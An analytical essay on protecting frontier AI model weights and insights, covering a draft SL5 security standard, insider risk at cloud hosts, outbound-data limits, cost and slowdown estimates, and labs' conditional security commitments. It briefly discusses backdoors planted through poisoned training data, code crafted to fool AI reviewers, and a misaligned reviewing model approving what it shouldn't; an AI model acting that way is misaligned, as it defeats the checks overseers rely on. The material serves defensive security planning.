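The duty to protect the weights falls on the lab first, since it decides which models to cover. But the lab may have no contract with the data centre's owner, so it has to put its terms into its contract with the hyperscaler and trust the hyperscaler to pass them on, as the draft's rule on subcontractors requires. Contracts also work mostly through the threat of damages after a failure, and damages can't recover stolen weights.

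SL5 would end ordinary renting. A hyperscaler couldn't manage an air-gapped cluster from its usual control rooms, so it would have to station vetted staff inside the Red Zone. Guards and repair workers would need level 5 status or an escort. The draft doesn't specify which of the three companies would certify the building.

### Are Amazon's employees Anthropic's insiders?

In November 2025, Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security policy. The policy promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, with no exception for those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all run Claude in many of their data centres. Habryka reasoned that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the thieves would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines, and a competent team could extract Claude's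 weights.

Habryka put only about a 6% chance on any of the three thinking an attempt worth the risk in the following year. The complaint was that a policy's wording should match what it actually commits to.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied that its ASL-3 protections apply everywhere, including in cloud environments. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said the scenario was out of scope anyway because the May 2025 amendment excluded sophisticated insiders. He interprets "insider" to mean anyone with authorised access, whoever employs them. He also doubted that these companies have teams for stealing from their partners, and said that at the models' current capability the main worry was terrorists acting alone or in small groups.

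Habryka answered that everyone else consulted took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own people. The policy defined sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights". Habryka estimated that this would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky did not believe that thousands of people at the cloud companies had authorised access to the weights. But Karnofsky admitted to thinking of authorised access to the weights themselves, and did not know why the policy's wording was broader.

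The policy's wording favours Habryka's reading. It listed "internal employees" and "corporate espionage teams" as separate threats, which makes little sense if a rival's spies count as insiders as soon as the rival hosts the model. When Anthropic introduced the protections in May 2025, it said they were meant to protect weights from non-state attackers, a category that would include a company such as Amazon.

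Karnofsky is more convincing about the danger itself. A cloud company that stole a customer's model would be committing a serious crime and risking its whole cloud business for something that would be out of date within months.

People in the thread also disagreed about whether such a theft would work. One commenter pointed to Nitro, the system underlying Amazon's cloud servers, which Amazon designed so that none of its staff can read customers' data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed it and found no gaps that would undermine the claim. Someone replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success, and that Anthropic itself had published a paper on what data centres would need to withstand them. Nitro is good evidence that an administrator can't take the data through software, but weak evidence that a team with tools and prolonged physical access would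 fail. It's also unclear how far a promise about customers' data covers weights held in an account run by Amazon's own team, as they are in Bedrock.

For SL5, the more worrying case is a foreign intelligence service recruiting a technician at the cloud company. This wouldn't require any executive's approval, and damage to Amazon's share price wouldn't deter the service. Neither side discussed this case in the argument over Anthropic's compliance because ASL-3 excludes state attackers of this kind.

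Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at RAND's SL4 once AI can automate AI research, along with controls that bind even a lab's chief executive. SL4 is one level below what Thiergart and colleagues want in the same situation. The policy adds that companies under a credible common safety regime wouldn't have to treat one another as threats to their weights. Such a regime would remove the threat in Habryka's scenario by agreement rather than by engineering. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations unilaterally.

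### What the drafters don't know

Thiergart and colleagues single out three open questions that could change the design, and there is much more reason to be hopeful about some than others.

The question about links between sites seems the most manageable. The draft leaves open whether any long-distance connection can withstand a top intelligence service, even with several encryption devices in a row. The US government and its contractors can use devices certified to a higher standard, which might help. If nothing is good enough, a lab could still be secure by carrying encrypted disks from site to site. That would be a painful restriction, because it would rule out, or at least drastically change, training a single model across distant data centres. The draft suggests exchanging updates once a day by disk, but calls the idea speculative.

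The second uncertainty is whether a private company can vet people well enough. Companies can use only sources that are legally open to them, and privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely they can monitor staff. It is also unclear how to screen foreign citizens as thoroughly. Government could help, but requiring security clearances probably wouldn't work. Thiergart considers the US clearance process too slow for the industry, and says a very high share of the labs' technical staff are not US citizens. The labs will therefore probably need a kind of vetting that doesn't exist yet.

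Detecting poisoned data is the hardest of the three, because nobody knows how to do it reliably. According to the draft, the best available defences are not sufficient against sophisticated attackers, and breakthroughs are necessary. Human reviewers don't make up for this, since they mostly see what the detector has already flagged. Rechecking old data with a better detector could reveal an attack, but the model may have finished training on that data by then. Until someone solves this, a lab could build every wall, chip and enclave in the draft and still train a model that an attacker had corrupted from outside.

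## How much would high security slow research and add to costs?

Some security measures, such as fences, guards and security keys, delay experiments by a few minutes at most. For protecting algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge that the two lowest levels of security impose little burden, and that a lab could probably reach the third while still working like a normal company. The fourth and fifth levels would change how people work every day.

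Most of the burden of SL5 comes from a few controls: rules about which code may run near the weights, limits on who may know what, deep vetting, a cap on outgoing data, a requirement to keep each weight enclave at one site, and special chips. All of them cost money, but the lost research time may well be a greater burden than the expense.

### Slower experiments

Researchers normally test how a model handles an odd input by opening a session, typing a few commands and looking at the result. The draft SL5 standard's rules on signed code and two-person approval forbid this inside a weight enclave. The air gap also cuts off the internet, so researchers can use a software package only if a screened copy is already inside. Interpretability research (the study of a model's internal workings) would probably suffer most, because it needs direct access to the weights and many quick, small experiments.

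Thiergart and colleagues limit the slowdown by letting most experiments run outside the enclaves. How much this helps depends on what share of a lab's research touches the protected weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the controls triple the time this work takes and don't affect the rest. Research overall would then take 10% longer if 5% of it touches the weights, and 40% longer if 20% does. In the second case, the lab would fall about three and a half months behind in a year. It therefore matters a lot whether a lab could cut direct access to a few dozen people, which RAND's experts disagreed about.

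The real effect could be smaller, because researchers already spend a lot of time waiting for computers. If an experiment queues for two days, a one-day review during that time adds no delay. The effect could also be larger, because people drop ideas that don't seem worth the paperwork, and those ideas don't appear in any statistics.

Brianna Rosen, the former White House official who criticised OpenAI's and Anthropic's defences, named isolation, supply-chain controls and restricted staff access as the necessary improvements. Free Press Journal reports that these could slow model development, but gives no figure. Anthropic's hardening effort in 2026 is the closest thing to a real case. If all 150 or so of the engineers it moved had stayed for three months, the effort would have taken nearly 40 years of engineering work, on top of the product features they would otherwise have built. This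 estimate covers only the one-off work, not how much the tighter access rules slow research from now on.

### Less sharing and harder hiring

When a lab divides knowledge into compartments, two teams can spend a month on the same problem without knowing it, and researchers can't combine ideas they aren't allowed to share. Thiergart said in 2025 that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret US programmes would bring "prohibitive productivity costs" to AI labs. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but Thiergart works with the labs' security staff and wants SL5 to succeed, so has little reason to exaggerate the obstacles.

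According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, security conflicts with productivity more when a lab is protecting insights than when it is protecting weights. A lab can secure a file of weights without restricting what its researchers say, but to protect an idea at the upper security levels, it may have to restrict their travel and communication. A lab that wanted SL5 only for its weights would avoid many of these restrictions, but the draft standard also covers research and software that would help a rival catch up.

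Classified research is the obvious source of evidence. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from RAND, the security firm Irregular and others, points to the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, which guard nuclear secrets and could host AI work. The laboratories show that people can do serious science under strict rules, but not how much the rules slow them down. Weapons laboratories also don't face the commercial pressure that AI companies do, with competitors releasing new products every few months.

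Strict vetting reduces the number of people a lab can hire. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly restrictive rules can slow research, make a lab less attractive to top talent and create single points of failure, such as when only one person has permission to fix something. The draft's restrictions on what weight custodians do after leaving would also deter some candidates, because a researcher who can't easily join a competitor loses much of their bargaining power.

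Thiergart doubted that labs could get their best engineers to move to the desert to be near a secure data centre. The draft reduces this problem by letting them stay in San Francisco, provided that the office meets the same building standards as the data centre.

### How low can the limit on outgoing data go?

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware that caps how fast data can leave an enclave, but they give no number. Each lab would set its own limit based on the size of its model and the threat it faces, and the draft lists the right thresholds as an open question. The table below uses illustrative figures of 2 terabytes for the weights and about 4 bytes per token for text.

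| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy out 2 terabytes | Text that fits through |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 megabytes per second | 3.2 years | 5,000 tokens per second |
| 0.1 megabytes per second | 231 days | 25,000 tokens per second |
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 250,000 tokens per second |
| 4 megabytes per second | 6 days | 1 million tokens per second |

A service that produces a million tokens a second needs the limit in the last row, and at that rate a thief could copy out the weights in under a week. Using the whole connection would cut off every customer, so somebody would notice. But a thief who used only a tenth of it would finish in 58 days, when the model would probably still be worth stealing. Splitting the service across ten enclaves wouldn't help much, because each would hold its own copy of the weights and a thief inside several could copy part of the weights from each.

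Internal research needs far less. The rate in the first row is enough for five hundred researchers to each read ten tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. Stealing the model at that rate would take more than three years, by which time it would be long obsolete.

Automated research falls somewhere in between. Ten thousand copies of a model writing 50 tokens a second each would produce 2 megabytes per second. Most of that is the model's reasoning, which doesn't have to leave the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the reasoning, summarising results inside the enclave, or sending out only a plan that less capable models then carry out. If one token in twenty leaves, 0.1 megabytes per second is enough, and the theft would take 231 days. But researchers outside the enclave couldn't read the model's reasoning to find out why an experiment went wrong, and weaker models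 will carry out some plans badly.

A careful lab would choose a lower limit than the table suggests, because a thief might settle for a rougher copy of the model that stores each number less precisely. A copy a quarter of the size would take a quarter of the time to steal. As models grow, they take longer to steal, which helps the defender. As Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge, the limit protects a model only if its weights are much larger than the output that has to leave.

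A model that serves customers is much harder to secure than one that a lab uses only for its own research. RAND noted in 2024 that customers expect a model to be available online at all times, which limits how far a company can isolate it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a scheme for lengthening the time needed to steal a model's weights covertly from minutes and hours to days and years. Until such a scheme works well enough for SL5, a lab that puts its best model in an enclave may have to give up most of the revenue from it. That loss is close to zero for a model like Anthropic's "Model 2", which the company had no plans to release.

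### Training at a single site

The limit also affects training. When a lab trains one model at two sites, the sites must keep exchanging updates, and a full update is roughly as large as the model. In conventional training they do this after every step, often within seconds. At 1 megabyte per second, one exchange of 2 terabytes would take 23 days.

Transfers that exceed the limit have to go on encrypted disks. A courier who delivers 2 terabytes once a day moves an average of 23 megabytes per second, far above any limit that makes sense for an enclave. But if a training step takes ten seconds, each site takes 8,640 steps between deliveries, and by then the two versions of the model may have drifted too far apart to combine usefully. The daily exchange that Thiergart and colleagues tentatively suggest is meant for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by making many attempts at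 a task and getting a score for each.

It is safest to assume that a lab would train each protected model at one site, and finding a large enough site could be a serious problem. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls limited power supply the most significant constraint on building data centres and says that about 60% of the capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026. Labs that can't get enough power at one site have a strong reason to combine several, which the draft makes difficult. The draft restricts an enclave to one "facility", but it also has rules for protected cables between buildings, so a campus with several buildings may count as one facility. That would make the restriction much easier to meet.

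### Waiting for chips

A lab that insists on accelerators with all the protections in the draft may have to wait for them while competitors buy the fastest ones available. According to Gekker and colleagues, leading firms estimate that developing tamper resistance against the most capable states will take 18 months to 4 years. The agenda also proposes a "secure weight module", a sealed device that would hold the model's weights, do all the computing inside and output only answers. Gekker and colleagues estimate that the complete device is several years from production.

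Security features can also make a chip slower. Confidential computing adds work whenever data crosses from one protected area to another, because one side encrypts it and the other decrypts it. A long calculation on data already inside the accelerator should lose little speed. Training could lose more, since thousands of accelerators constantly exchange results, and the draft requires them to encrypt everything they send one another.

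Gekker and colleagues say the field still needs thorough benchmarks covering different chips, models and kinds of work. A percentage measured on one chip processing customers' questions would be a poor guide to a training run on 50,000 chips. Their figure for the secure weight module, a loss of less than 10%, is a design target for a device that nobody has built.

Some of this hardware may partly pay for itself. Banks, hospitals and governments want assurance that an AI company's staff can't read their data, and confidential computing can provide it. Gekker and colleagues say that a few customers already require it. This demand makes confidential computing easier to justify financially than shielded walls.

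### What the published estimates are worth

Two organisations have published cost estimates. One of them, the American Security Project, says the United States needs to spend $2 billion more than projected on cyber and physical defences for AI data centres by 2030. It shows no calculation, and its only source for the figure is a general guide to data centre prices by the firm Encor Advisors. Its report is about keeping data centres running through power failures, drone strikes and cyberattacks, not about SL5. The $2 billion is about 0.4% of the more than $500 billion that the report says has already gone into new AI data centres. I-beams, shielded racks and vetted guards at every major site would surely cost more than $2 billion.

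The other estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that has proposed a national "sprint" towards SL5. IFP estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities, owned by the government and run jointly with companies, would cost tens of billions of dollars. It gives no method for this figure either, and doesn't separate the cost of security from that of a large data centre, which would be very expensive anyway. If a site cost $30 billion and security accounted for a tenth of that, security would cost $3 billion, but the proposal doesn't provide enough detail to tell whether a tenth is the right share.

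| Estimate | What it covers | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 year | Reaching SL3 | No derivation shown | Gekker and colleagues |
| 2 to 3 years | Reaching SL4 | No derivation shown | Gekker and colleagues |
| At least 5 years | Reaching SL5, with government help | No derivation shown | Gekker and colleagues |
| 18 months to 4 years | Tamper resistance against top states | Estimates from leading firms | Gekker and colleagues |
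| By 2028 or 2029 | Being able to switch to SL5 | A goal, not a forecast | Thiergart and colleagues |
| $2 billion by 2030 | Extra defences for US AI data centres | A general price guide; no calculation | American Security Project |
| Tens of billions of dollars | Full-scale SL5 facilities | No method given | IFP |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is less specific, but it also says that closing the gaps would require substantial investment and that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would likely take years.

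The time estimates are more trustworthy than the prices, if only because many of the people who made them have worked on the problem for years. But those people aren't neutral. Irregular sells security assessments to AI labs, and the agenda discloses that the company could profit from the agenda's recommendations. The labs' record also suggests that the estimates are optimistic, or that the labs haven't tried as hard as the estimates assume. In May 2025 Thiergart informally guessed that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. That step should take about a year, but eighteen months later the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3.

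The five-year minimum for SL5 is also hard to reconcile with the Task Force's target. Five years from the agenda's publication in July 2026 is mid-2031, and even five years from the Task Force's founding is 2030. Either the minimum or the target is probably wrong, and large construction projects seldom finish early.

### Can a lab prepare cheaply and switch later?

To address all these drawbacks, the Task Force proposes optionality, which means preparing for SL5 now but postponing the slowdown until a lab needs it. IFP argues that such preparation does not in itself slow AI progress. This is mostly true of research speed, but the preparation is still expensive, as IFP's own request for tens of billions shows.

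Much of the preparation is cheap. A lab can design its enclaves, list the software they would have to run, measure how much data its researchers need to take out of them, and put security terms into new contracts. It can also tell chip makers which features it wants, although they will take the request more seriously if the lab places an order.

Secure buildings and chips are expensive, and a lab has to pay for them before it knows whether it will need the security. But it can use a shielded building as an ordinary data centre and leave a chip's security features switched off. If it never switches to high security, it loses only the extra amount it paid for those features and the shielding.

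Staff are different because vetting goes out of date. The draft calls for regular new checks, so a lab that wants a thousand people ready to move has to keep investigating all of them. They have to answer intrusive questions about their lives to prepare for an emergency that may never happen, and some will refuse or leave. The lab therefore loses some research by maintaining this part of optionality, even if it never uses it.

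Switching to SL5 within six months seems realistic for a lab that already has a finished model, a suitable building, the right chips, vetted staff and software that it has tested in an enclave. It would then have to move the weights, connect the offices and get people used to the rules. A six-month switch seems very unlikely for a lab that has only an empty shielded building and written plans. Its researchers would find out all at once how many of their tools stop working without the internet. For comparison, Anthropic's hardening effort involved most teams and took from early April to early summer, and it changed far less than SL5 would.

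Switching also can't undo an earlier theft. If a lab trains a model at SL3 and then moves it into an enclave, a foreign intelligence service may already have a copy. An attack hidden in the training data would also move into the enclave with the model. To protect a model throughout its life, the lab would have to switch before training starts, when it can only guess how capable the model will be. IFP suggests using small pilot sites as emergency homes for models that turn out after training to be critical. That is much better than leaving them where they are, but they could already have been stolen or compromised.

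The pilots are also a good idea because IFP wants them to run finished models, not train new ones from scratch, and to serve government users, who would need far less output than the public. A lab could also put one research team under the full SL5 rules for three months while a similar team worked normally. With only two teams the result would be rough, but it would be a better guide than guessing to how much SL5 would slow research, and it would show which rules cause most of the delay.

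### What AI tools could save

Most of these estimates assume that people will do the security work at the usual human speed. That assumption is becoming less reliable, especially for software. IFP says a leading lab's code can run to billions of lines, which no security team could check by hand.

The most reliable way to check code is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program can never do certain things, in a form that a computer can check. This has been extremely expensive. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. But AI models have become far better at programming. According to Gekker and colleagues, AI systems solved fewer than 14% of real-world coding tasks in early 2024, while the top models solved more than 75% by late 2025. Writing proofs about code is similar work, and because the computer rejects wrong proofs, a lab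 can let a model keep trying. If models take over most of this work, a plan that relies on verified software will become much cheaper.

A proof about a program covers only the property it states, which is usually much narrower than security. For example, it might show that the program can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a certain size, without ruling out errors on larger inputs or other kinds of flaw. Still, a weight enclave suits such proofs unusually well, because it is supposed to contain as little software as possible. A lab could verify only the few programs that touch the weights.

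AI could also shorten the delay that researchers would notice most, which comes from the rule that only tested and signed code may run. If a model can review an experiment's code in minutes, the rule would cause a minor delay instead of a day's wait. In the earlier example with a 20% share, work on the weights took three times as long and the lab fell three and a half months behind each year. If AI review meant that this work took only one and a half times as long, the lab would fall about one month behind each year.

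The reviewing model then becomes a target itself. Thiergart and colleagues warn about code written to fool AI reviewers, and a misaligned model could approve something it shouldn't. Gekker and colleagues add that AI systems often write insecure code, so a lab that uses them to produce more software without checking it properly could become less secure. Human reviewers would probably still have to check a sample, and anything that touches the weights directly.

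AI tools will save much less on security measures other than software. They may help to design a tamper-resistant chip, but the manufacturer still has to make and test it. People also still have to install shielding and interview references for background checks.

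## Why would a company acting alone do too little?

A lab that adopts strict security must pay for the buildings and vetted staff itself and loses months of research, while much of the benefit goes to other people. IFP grants that AI companies have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property, but expects them to invest too little in security for two reasons. First, companies bear only a fraction of the harm that a compromised model could do. For example, a foreign government might plant a backdoor in a model (a hidden way of controlling it) for use in a future war, and the company's profits wouldn't suffer until the war came. Second, companies are racing one another, so a lab that invests heavily in security while its competitors don't will fall behind.

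Externalities and racing need different remedies, even though the visible result of both is a lab with weak security that says it can't do much better alone.

### What a theft costs the owner

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a security upgrade costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of a theft from 20% to 2%. If a theft would cost the lab $2 billion, the upgrade saves the lab $360 million on average, so the lab won't buy it. If the theft would also cost other people $20 billion, the upgrade saves them $3.6 billion on average, and society as a whole would want it. The lab would buy the upgrade for selfish reasons only if a theft would cost it more than about $5.6 billion.

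A leading lab could well lose that much if a competitor began selling a stolen copy of its model at half the price. But an intelligence service that runs its copy in a closed facility takes no customers away, and if nobody discovers the theft, the lab isn't embarrassed either. Self-interest therefore gives a lab good reasons to keep out criminals and corporate spies, but much weaker reasons to keep out states.

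This roughly matches the *Financial Times* report, which put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The match doesn't prove that externalities are the cause, because SL4 is also much harder to reach, and even a lab trying as hard as it could might be at SL3 today.

### Two labs that need each other

In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated weakest-link problems with a low-lying island where each landowner builds a stretch of the dike. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so building the others any higher wastes money. Hirshleifer found that people cooperate better on this kind of problem than on most public goods, because an owner who skimps floods their own land along with everyone else's. Cooperation fails when owners expect a neighbour to skimp.

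Two labs deciding whether to adopt high security are in a similar position if a thief who can't get into one will rob the other. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that high security costs each lab 2 units and brings a benefit only if both adopt it. The outcome depends on who gets the benefit.

| | If joint adoption is worth 3 to each lab | If joint adoption is worth 1 to each lab and 10 to the public |
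|---|---|---|
| Both adopt | Each lab is 1 better off | Each lab is 1 worse off; the public is 10 better off |
| Only one adopts | The adopter is 2 worse off | The adopter is 2 worse off |
| Neither adopts | No change | No change |

If each lab gains 3 when both adopt high security, neither has a reason to drop out, since it would save 2 but lose 3. But if neither has adopted it, neither has a reason to start alone, since it would spend 2 and gain nothing. Each lab therefore needs assurance about the other, and should adopt high security if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is more than two in three. If five labs all had to be secure before any of them benefited, each would need to be about 90% sure of each of the other four. Inspections or a shared deadline could provide that confidence without subsidies.

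When each lab gains only 1, a lab would refuse to adopt high security even if it were certain that the other would adopt it, because adopting would leave it 1 worse off. Joint adoption would produce benefits of 12 for a cost of 4, but somebody has to pay the labs or compel them. A payment of slightly more than 1 per lab would make joint adoption worthwhile, though each lab would still have to trust the other. A payment of more than 2 would persuade a lab to adopt high security whatever the other did. Fines of the same size for refusing would have the same effect.

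Racing complicates this, because how much a lab loses by tightening security also depends on what its competitors do. In an earlier example, strict controls put a lab three and a half months behind in a year. If every competitor accepted the same controls, none would fall behind the others, although all would lose ground to anyone outside the arrangement. Each lab would therefore lose less by adopting the controls jointly than by acting alone, which could be enough to make them worthwhile for some labs without a subsidy.

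A promise to adopt high security "if the others do" solves only the problem of trust. A lab that would lose out even if everyone adopted it can safely make the same promise, as long as it expects someone to hold out. Outsiders will find it hard to tell this lab from one that means it. One clue is whether the lab lets outsiders check its security and helps pay for ways to check everyone else's, since a lab that wants joint adoption has a reason to do both.

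### When a competitor leaks the same secret

The two-lab game simply assumes that security is useless unless both labs have it. *Interdependent Security* (2003), by Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal, explains why one company's carelessness can reduce another's incentive to be careful. Its main example is airlines. An airline can screen every bag its own passengers check in, but it also loads bags transferred from other airlines. According to investigators, the suitcase bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 had started its journey on another airline's flight from Malta.

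Much the same is true of algorithmic insights, because several labs often know the same technique. Suppose a lab would lose 100 if a foreign competitor learned a certain method, and there is a 20% chance that the competitor steals it from the lab. Good security would reduce that chance to zero, so it is worth 20 to the lab if every other lab that knows the method is secure. But if another lab is careless, and there is a 40% chance that the method leaks from there, the first lab's security matters only in the remaining 60% of cases and is worth 12. If security costs 15, the lab will pay for it only if the others are careful.

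Kunreuther and Heal also showed that persuading a few companies to be careful can sometimes lead the whole industry to follow, because each company that becomes careful makes care more worthwhile for the rest.

Labs that share a hyperscaler face a more direct version of the airline problem. If an attacker can get from one customer's machines into the system that manages the cluster, a lab may be harmed by another customer's mistake.

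### Five targets

With more than two labs, security is rarely all or nothing, and we can estimate how much one lab achieves alone. Suppose that five developers each have a 20% chance of having their best model stolen over the next few years, that high security would cut this to 2%, and that the thefts are independent. Without high security, the chance that all five avoid theft is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the chance of at least one theft is 67%.

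| Developers with high security | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| One | 60% |
| Four | 26% |
| All five | 10% |

The first developer to act spends a lot and reduces the overall risk by 7 percentage points, while the last spends the same and reduces it by about 17. Security is therefore worth more when others have it too, but it still has some value without them. The 7-point figure may be too high, because a thief who fails at one lab can try harder at the next. It may also understate what the first developer achieves if each theft does separate damage because different thieves get different models. In that case, each developer that protects itself prevents the same amount of harm whatever the others do.

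The calculation also treats the five models as equally attractive, but thieves want the best one. If the leader's model is worth 10 to a thief, each of the other four is worth 4, and only the best stolen model matters, then the leader adopting high security alone achieves about two-fifths of what all five could achieve together. With five equal models, one developer achieves only about an eighth. The leader therefore has a weak case for claiming that its efforts are pointless unless everyone joins in.

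This helps less when the lead is small. If the followers' models are worth 9 instead of 4, the leader's share falls to about a sixth, and the weakest-link argument is nearly as strong as before. Labs overtake one another within months, so the lead will often be small. It will probably be largest, and matter most, if one lab automates AI research before the others.

### What Google and OpenAI have promised

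The three leading US labs all include some version of this reasoning in their safety policies, the voluntary documents describing what they'll do as their models become more dangerous.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, recommends a security level for each dangerous capability:

- For models that could contribute to severe harm through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or manipulation, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which is SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals.
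- For models that have already made AI progress substantially faster, it recommends SL3.
- For models that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost, it recommends SL4.

This is a little more than IFP found when it complained that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 security for models that could help cause mass casualties.

Google openly weighs security against what it calls costs to innovation. It accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but thinks automated defences and social adaptation make higher security "likely not warranted". It accepts substantial costs for models that need SL4, because anyone who had one and enough computers could quickly build far more powerful models. But it says the whole frontier AI field must adopt that level of security, and that its recommendations will be "of limited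 social utility" unless everyone applies them.

This is a softer position than refusing SL4 unless others adopt it. Google still recommends the level and says its actual security may often exceed its recommendations. But the framework doesn't strictly require Google to reach the recommended level. Google can keep developing and releasing a model if it judges its security "adequate", and one ground it gives is that its security matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models.

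If every lab had that clause, each could justify its security by pointing to the others. Three labs at SL3 could all call SL3 adequate, and three labs at SL2 could say the same of SL2. The clause guards against one lab falling behind the rest of the industry, but it doesn't raise security if the whole industry's is low. The claim of limited social utility also looks exaggerated if Google's model is the best available, because that is when Google's own security does the most good.

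OpenAI doesn't specify a RAND level. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), models with "High" capabilities need fairly conventional protections, such as strict access limits, multi-factor authentication, layered defences and independent audits. In AI research, a model reaches the next level, "Critical", if it is a superhuman research scientist or lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the usual time. OpenAI promised to halt further development of any Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out what those would be.

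OpenAI also allows itself to relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, but its conditions are stricter than Google's. It must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, judge that relaxing wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly admit the change, and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions do restrain a race to the bottom, but only imperfectly, because a lab that is slightly better than a very careless competitor can still be quite careless. It's also hard to see how OpenAI could rigorously confirm how well a competitor guards its weights, since competitors keep this secret for good reasons.

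The promise to halt was tested on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI decided that its coming model Astra might have Critical abilities in cybersecurity. It kept a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs on hold until they met new security requirements, while other work on the model continued. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists malicious users and harmful actions by the model itself as the dangers its safeguards had to cover, but not theft of the weights.

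That omission is strange because the model can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance, and a thief with the weights could remove the safeguards against both dangers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) does mention stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints as protections against theft, but it doesn't say what class of attacker they should stop.

OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's separate document for complying with Californian and European law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, lists encryption of weights, approval by several people, staff screening and restricted outgoing traffic. It gives no RAND level either, but it has no exception for when competitors are careless.

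### Anthropic's conditional commitments

Anthropic used to promise more than either of them, but it stopped in February 2026. It now recommends SL4 to the whole industry without committing to follow that recommendation alone. The recommendation applies to the automation of AI research, and also to a model that could stand in for the few world-class specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon.

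Anthropic explains this as a collective action problem. If one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

An appendix adds three commitments that depend on what competitors do. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research.

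| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and to delay development and release until it can | Ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it does | One competitor without good safeguards is enough to cancel it |
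| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | No promise to delay |

The promise that applies when Anthropic is in the lead is the most valuable of the three, because its own security matters most then. The promise that applies when all competitors are careful directly addresses the trust problem in the two-lab game.

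Neither covers the situation that seems most likely, in which several labs approach automated research at about the same time and at least one of them is insecure. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. That statement has some value, but it isn't a commitment. Anthropic also says it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

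Two procedural rules also make it harder for Anthropic to use competitors as an excuse without anyone noticing. If it justifies going ahead partly by arguing that other developers' models are just as risky, it must publish a comparison with its competitors. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must approve the risk report.

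### Was Anthropic right to change its policy?

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund compare Anthropic's new policy with its old one. Anthropic had described the old policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until its safeguards kept the risks acceptable, which implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. For more capable models, the safeguards included security at about SL4.

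The old commitment was always a little less firm than it looked. The first version, from 2023, allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor heading recklessly for imminent catastrophe. The second version broadened this considerably, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

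Both policies depend on competitors. Under the old one, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if others were careless, whereas under the new one it begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if others are careful or if it has a clear lead. This change would make little difference if labs could see one another's security. Since they mostly can't, Anthropic will often stay with the weaker safeguards it now starts with.

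Anthropic gave three reasons for the change:

- Its capability thresholds turned out to be vague. Its models approached some of them, and it couldn't tell whether they had crossed, which made for a weak case when it asked others to act.
- The political climate had turned against regulation, so government help didn't arrive as Anthropic had hoped.
- The safeguards it had planned for the most capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve.

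Anthropic illustrates how hard the safeguards could be by quoting RAND's statement that SL5 is not currently possible. That is a fair point about SL5, but Anthropic moved SL4 out of its own commitments. SL4 is hard and slow to reach, but the RAND quotation doesn't show that a company needs its competitors' cooperation to reach it.

Anthropic's unilateral promises also seem to have had some success. It put its ASL-3 protections in place at what it calls reasonable cost, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. This is some evidence for the tipping that Kunreuther and Heal described, in which one company's investment in security leads others to invest, although writing a framework is much cheaper than building a secure enclave for model weights.

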